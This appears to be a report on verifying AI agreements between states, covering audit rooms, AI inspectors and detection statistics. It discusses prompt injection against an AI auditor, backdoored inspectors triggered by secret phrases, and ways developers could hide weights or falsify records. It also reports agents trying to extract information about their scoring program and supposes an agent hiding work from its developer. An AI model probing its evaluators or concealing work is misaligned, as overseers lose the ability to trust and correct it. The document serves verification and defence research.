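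Whistleblower programmes are meant to raise *q*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million. However, a government supported these informants, while an employee who reports on a secret state project might face prison.

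Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Staff could read the parts of the declaration that concerned their work and say whether they were true. Interviewers could notice inconsistencies between the accounts of people who had agreed to lie. To discourage false accusations, the programme would pay only for information that someone else could confirm. Baker and colleagues don't know how well such programmes would work against a state that let only a few loyal people know what it was hiding.

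Arms control offers some evidence that monitoring declared sites can miss activity elsewhere. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium in buildings it hadn't declared. The records at the declared sites were largely irrelevant to that work, and inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the war.

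Informants and spies have sometimes filled this gap. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and built a huge secret programme anyway. Western governments learned much about its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, more than a decade after the treaty took effect. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA, too, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

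Intelligence can also be wrong. In 2002 the American and British governments asserted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles. A tip about a hidden AI site should therefore lead to an inspection before anyone makes an accusation, and the agreement has to give inspectors the right to visit sites the developer never declared. Even then, the owner could erase a copy of the weights before the inspectors arrived.

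### Which routes depend on a single check

The table treats each route separately, but a hidden site that also needed stolen weights would give the verifier two chances at detection. The table assumes that whoever has the model keeps it private. If they sold access, an inspector could also test the service's answers.

| Route | Chip records | Power and buildings | Outgoing traffic | Account records | People and intelligence | Depends on one check alone? |
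|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site with 10,000 chips | Yes | Yes, unless well hidden | No | No | Yes | No |
| Undeclared site with 100 chips, made after tracking began | Yes | No | No | No | Weak | Nearly: chip records |
| Undeclared site with 100 older chips | No | No | No | No | Weak | Yes: people and intelligence |
| Weights hidden in answers by an intruder | No | No | Yes | Weak | Weak | Nearly: outgoing traffic |
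| Weights carried out by staff, or copied before inspection began | No | No | No | No | Weak | Yes: people and intelligence |
| Model distilled from answers | No | No | No | Yes | Weak | Nearly: account records |
| Partner outside the agreement | Weak | No | If the weights left by network | No | Yes | Yes, if the weights left on a drive: people and intelligence |
| Exempted use above its limit | If inspectors may count chips | Weak | No | No | Weak | Nearly: the chip count |
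| Published weights | No | No | No | No | No | No check can restore the claim |

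## Turning the evidence into a finding

An inspection of the hypothetical developer would produce reruns, alarms, account comparisons and perhaps a tip from an engineer. Most of this evidence comes from records that the developer would never give a foreign government. The verifier needs a conclusion it can rely on without seeing those records, and the developer needs to know that only that conclusion will leave its premises.

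### How warhead inspectors handled the same problem

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since about 1990. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its gamma rays, but the measurements would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The laboratories therefore built information barriers, machines that take the measurements and show the inspector only the result of an agreed test.

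*Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes an early example from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. CIVET analyses the gamma rays and displays only "go" or "no-go". Its designers kept it simple so that both sides could inspect it. It has one custom circuit board, no operating system and no memory apart from four removable cards. The inspecting side supplies one card, which holds a check code for every word of the agreed program, and the processor stops if a word doesn't match its code. The US Department of Energy tried CIVET on warheads and their components in exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*.

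Russian specialists then examined the design for ways to cheat. Their list includes a memory chip disguised as a capacitor, a hidden radiation source behind a wall, and software that gives a false result when it detects a radioactive label. To guard against doctored parts, the two sides could pick components at random from a large batch and take some apart.

*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a later machine, TRIS, with two processors in a welded steel case. One handles the secret measurement and the other runs the operator's keypad and screen. Once the measurement begins, only whole-number codes pass between them, each standing for a fixed message. The host country supplies the machine because protecting the warhead's design takes priority. To check the software, the inspector types in a number, and the machine hashes its software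 together with that number. The hash must match the result from an identical machine whose software is known to be correct.

TRIS also allows for measurement error and normal variation between warheads. It confirms a match if the squared differences from the template average less than four times what these would produce. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that keeps the basic design, including the split between the two processors.

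An inspector of AI records could adopt the fixed output, the jointly checked software and the agreed tolerance. The simple hardware is harder to adopt, because rerunning a large model takes powerful chips that nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya writes that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips.

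### The audit room

Cankaya's alternative lets each side trust only its own computers. The sealed computers described earlier would form at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters would use different hardware and software from different suppliers, so that one hidden flaw couldn't compromise all three. The whole installation might fit in three server racks inside the developer's data centre.

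Every cluster receives the same records and questions through fibre splitters, and nothing leaves until the clusters' answers match. The link that brings in the verifier's questions is one-way because it has only a laser at the sending end and only a receiver at the other. The answers leave through a device that the developer controls, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back and changes its timing. This removes any message hidden in the brightness or timing of the pulses. A copy of the outgoing signal returns to the verifier's cluster, which can check that the developer hasn't altered the answer.

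The clusters still need fast chips to rerun inference, and those chips may be untrustworthy. Each side's small trusted computer therefore gives the chips the inputs but withholds the recorded output, so a compromised chip can't copy that output to fake a match.

Choosing the third party may be difficult in a deal between two rivals. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral arms control agreements. In multilateral agreements, 47 per cent of the mechanisms used a treaty organisation or another outside body. The United States and China could use only two clusters, but there would be no majority if the two disagreed.

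Nobody has yet built a complete audit room and tested it by attacking it. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that workshop participants mostly agreed on a minimum version, with monitoring devices outside the chips and a verification cluster with limited output. Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, lists both the security of such servers and the reporting of results as "not on track" in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*.

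For now, people do this work. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They took no payment and published their findings, but OpenAI redacted some quantitative detail from METR's report (2026) to protect its intellectual property. In an audit room, the parties would instead agree, before anyone saw the evidence, on what could be released.

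### An AI inspector that can give only four answers

Cankaya describes a simple AI inspector that Hausenloy and Li have demonstrated. They gave Claude additional software and had it read a recording of a chip's power use, utilization, memory, clock speed and temperature. Claude judged whether the chip was training a model or running one, and how large the model was, and reported its confidence and the signals it had relied on.

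Cankaya gives no accuracy figures, so the demonstration shows only that such an inspector is possible. The evidence is stronger for the purpose-trained classifiers described earlier, because researchers have measured their accuracy. A language model could be more flexible, since the parties could change its instructions when a rule changed. Its list of signals would also help a developer dispute a verdict, although the list could reveal more than the verdict alone. Neither method can correct readings that the developer has falsified.

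*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a stricter design and reports results. An AI auditor runs in an enclave protected by confidential computing. It reads private files and answers the verifier's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Another AI agent, working for the verifier, breaks a broad question into smaller ones that the auditor can answer this way.

The developer limits the number of questions, for instance to 40. Each answer is one of four, so a session can reveal at most:

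40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

That is far too little to copy a model's weights. But the limit applies to each session, and four sessions could reveal enough bits for a 256-bit secret key. Even one bit could reveal whether the developer plans to start a large training run next week. Rowstron suggests letting the developer approve each question before the auditor answers it.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. He asked the verifier whether the code implemented the paper and whether the results seemed to come from the code. When he gave it the right papers, it answered "yes" to 37 of the 42 questions, and its five other answers appeared correct to a human reader. When he gave it the wrong papers, it answered "no" all 42 times. The audits with the right papers each took about 20 to 85 minutes.

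The system was less reliable on questions of judgement. Rowstron also asked whether the code seemed complete and tested, how good it was, and whether it used cryptography correctly. The code was the same in both rounds, so a different paper shouldn't have affected these answers, but 18 of 63 changed. In the first round, the system rated one program complete, although another AI tool found that its source files were empty skeletons.

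Rowstron checked the auditor's answers with another tool, Google's Gemini CLI. It agreed with all the answers about whether the code matched the right paper, but disputed 11 others. Because the auditor also ran on Gemini, the two may have made the same mistakes. Rowstron had only simulated the enclave, and the auditor sent material to Google's model outside it. A state would be unlikely to accept that arrangement for its developers' secrets.

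### Deceiving or corrupting the inspector

A developer could plant an instruction in its records, such as a note telling the auditor to ignore errors, and customers could do the same in their prompts. Rowstron thinks the auditor can't avoid reading such text, since it has to read the files to judge them. In his design, the developer must commit to every file before the audit, and both sides sign a running hash of what the auditor reads, so a planted instruction might still work but would leave signed evidence.

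The weakness is that the developer holds the key to the full transcript, so the verifier would need a court or a treaty provision to obtain it. The verifier can also ask the auditor whether the files contain planted instructions, though a successful instruction might make the auditor answer "false". A separate inspector that looks only for planted instructions would be a better safeguard, especially if it used a different model.

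Shared errors are harder to deal with. If all three clusters ran the same AI inspector, their agreement would show that nobody had tampered with the calculation, but not that the inspector had judged correctly. If each ran a different model, they might often disagree even when nobody had tampered with anything. The parties could use both approaches by choosing several models beforehand, running each one identically on all three clusters, and combining the models' verdicts by a fixed rule.

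An AI inspector might also miss the behaviour it is meant to find. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could use a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to find records for further review. A company's own model can already work with its software and formats, but it may excuse the same things as the agents whose work it is reading. The agents under inspection may also try to learn how the inspector works. According to METR, during the July incident OpenAI's agents tried to extract information about the program that scored them.

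Whoever trained the AI inspector could have taught it to pass any session containing a secret phrase. EleutherAI, a research group, notes that developers can train models to conceal information or state falsehoods. CIVET's inspectors could take a chip apart, but Cankaya lists detecting hidden behaviour in AI systems as an open problem.

The best practical remedy is to measure the inspector's performance continually. Each side could add sessions with known answers to the records, some forbidden and some innocent, without telling the other which ones it added. This would reveal carelessness or bias, though not a secret phrase that no test included. The inspector should also read related sessions together, because *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) finds that AI judges miss some violations when they read one record at a time.

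Cankaya's design adds another safeguard by letting the parties reopen old records with newer software. A developer would then have to deceive the current inspector and every later one for as long as the records lasted. But according to an article in War on the Rocks, improved AI analysis makes it easier to infer unrelated secrets as well as to detect violations. The limits on output therefore matter more as the inspector improves.

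Given these weaknesses, an AI inspector's alarm should start an investigation and never count as a finding of breach by itself.

### How much detection is enough

No inspection will catch every breach, so the parties have to decide how likely detection needs to be. Cankaya borrows an answer from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied a "covert adversary", someone willing to cheat but anxious not to be caught. If *d* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the expected gain, cheating doesn't pay when:

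*d* × *C* > *G*

If a developer would lose ten times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, a detection rate above 10 per cent should deter it. This is much easier to achieve than making cheating impossible. The relevant rate is the one for the method the cheater would choose. Cankaya adds that a state could secretly rehearse an attack on a copy of the inspection system, and use the attack only once it worked reliably.

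The rule also assumes that detection leads to blame. Suppose the inspector notices 95 per cent of violations, but the developer convinces everyone that the mismatch was a malfunction in nine out of ten of those cases. The developer is then blamed for only 9.5 per cent of violations, which makes cheating worthwhile again.

Deterrence may not work on some cheats. A state that expected a decisive advantage might accept the risk, as might an employee about to leave the country. Later punishment might not deter an AI agent that was hiding work from its own developer. Deterring the developer wouldn't stop that agent, so the developer would also need to limit what the agent could do.

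### Telling a fault from a breach

A single mismatch is weak evidence, because honest developers get some too. Suppose a test wrongly flags one honest record in 1,000. In 3,000 checks a month, an honest developer would get about three flags, and one that had falsified 0.1 per cent of its records would get about six. Five flags in a month could come from either developer. Over a year, the totals would be about 36 and 72, and chance would rarely make one developer look like the other.

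This comparison works only if the verifier knows how often mismatches occur when the developer is honest. A developer planning to cheat could cause harmless mismatches during a trial period so that the verifier comes to see a high rate as normal. The parties should therefore measure the rate on machines they both control.

The direction of the errors can be more informative than their number. Suppose the inspector finds 20 mislabelled sessions, all of them internal sessions recorded as customer use. If a software fault were equally likely to mislabel sessions in either direction, the chance of all 20 errors favouring the developer would be about one in a million.

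Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more, that ends by attributing a mismatch to error or malice. He leaves the steps themselves open. For the invented declaration, they might be:

| Step | What happens | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | All the clusters run the check again | Whether the mismatch was a passing fault in the audit room |
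| Replay exactly | They use the recorded software and batch sizes | Whether rounding explains it |
| Widen the search | They check other records from the same server, hour and account | Whether the mismatches follow a machine or a user |
| Reproduce the fault | The developer shows the suspected fault happening again | A cause, without the session's text |
| Open the record | A few approved people from each side read the session in the audit room | Whether the text shows a breach |

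Most mismatches should be resolved in the first two steps, with almost nothing disclosed. Widening the search is often the most informative step, because a broken chip would spoil both customers' and researchers' sessions. Each step needs a deadline so that the developer can't delay until the evidence is gone.

Some cases will remain unexplained. The parties could allow a fixed number of these each year and treat any excess as grounds for a wider inspection.

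### The finding on the invented declaration

Suppose the invented developer and its verifier have hourly commitments, an audit room, the full text of every session and an assessor inside the company, but no sensors precise enough to account for all the chips' work. Suppose also that the inspector has made 3,000 reruns and 388 traces of customer tokens, screened every session for attack code, and resolved every alarm without finding a breach.

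The finding should treat each of the seven propositions separately. In the table below, "not tested" means no check could have reliably revealed a breach large enough to matter.

| Proposition | Confirmed | Confirmed within a margin | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared weights produced every recorded output | Nothing | At most 8 billion tokens came from anything else | Nothing |
| The records include every session | Customers' sessions, if the customers' own records are honest | Nothing | Internal sessions |
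| Only the 40 organisations and the developer's staff used the model | Every account in the log belonged to one of them | Nothing | Who was using each account |
| Internal use was at most 20 per cent | Nothing | At most 19.4 per cent of recorded tokens, if the assessor could recognise disguised internal work | The effect of unrecorded sessions |
| Nobody used the model for the forbidden purpose | Nothing | At most one session of the kinds used to test the screening software | Attacks split between sessions or disguised in new ways |
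| The accelerators ran nothing else | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |
| The weights ran nowhere else | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |

The margin for attack code comes from screening every session instead of a sample. With the two-stage review described earlier, the software would catch about 90 per cent of forbidden sessions. If there were two such sessions, it would miss both about 1 per cent of the time. This holds only if its misses are independent and real attackers' sessions are no harder to detect than the test cases.

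The inspector can't confirm that the developer kept to the cap on internal use as written, because unrecorded internal sessions could have pushed use above it. A verdict of "pass" on the whole declaration would hide this gap. It would be more accurate to report that the inspector found no breach but could not test several of the promises.

The limits on false outputs and mislabelled tokens each have up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the limit on attack code has about a 1 per cent chance, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be 11 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the inspector could make about 3,900 reruns and 507 traces.

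The finding would fit in a very short message, because the parties would have fixed the margins and the wording beforehand, leaving only the verdicts to send. Each proposition has up to three parts, and each part needs one of four answers, the fourth being "refuted", so the verdicts contain at most 42 bits.

The verifier then has to decide whether deterrence is strong enough where testing is impossible. If it thinks informants and intelligence agencies would have only a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret copy of the weights, the developer's loss if caught would have to be more than ten times what it stood to gain.
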